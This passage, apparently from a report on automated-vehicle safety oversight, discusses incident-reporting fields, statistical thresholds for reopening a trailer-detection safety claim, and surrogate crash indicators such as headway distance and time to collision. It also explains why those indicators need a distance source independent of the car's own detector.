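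Consumer Reports wants every incident report to state whether a relevant system failure occurred, whether the system asked a human to intervene, and how many miles the fleet has driven in automated mode. A crash with no reported failure and no request for intervention is a strong candidate for an undetected error. The Tempe car, for example, reported no failure during its trip. Calculating the rate of such cases requires the fleet's mileage.

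A safety claim should specify in advance how many events would reopen it. If the trailer claim holds, 100,000 encounters contain at most 16 undetected misses on average, and there is only about a 2 percent chance of 25 or more. The fleet records only the misses that end in a crash or a takeover, so its count is lower than the true number.

Regulators are also considering safety indicators that can be measured without a crash. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a European Commission presentation from October 2026 that reported tests of two of them on a US driving study with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance. Both indicators need a correct distance. If the car's own detector supplies the distance and misses a trailer, both indicators stay normal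 until the impact. Manufacturers should compute them from another source, such as raw lidar points, and also record sudden braking and impacts from the car's motion sensors.
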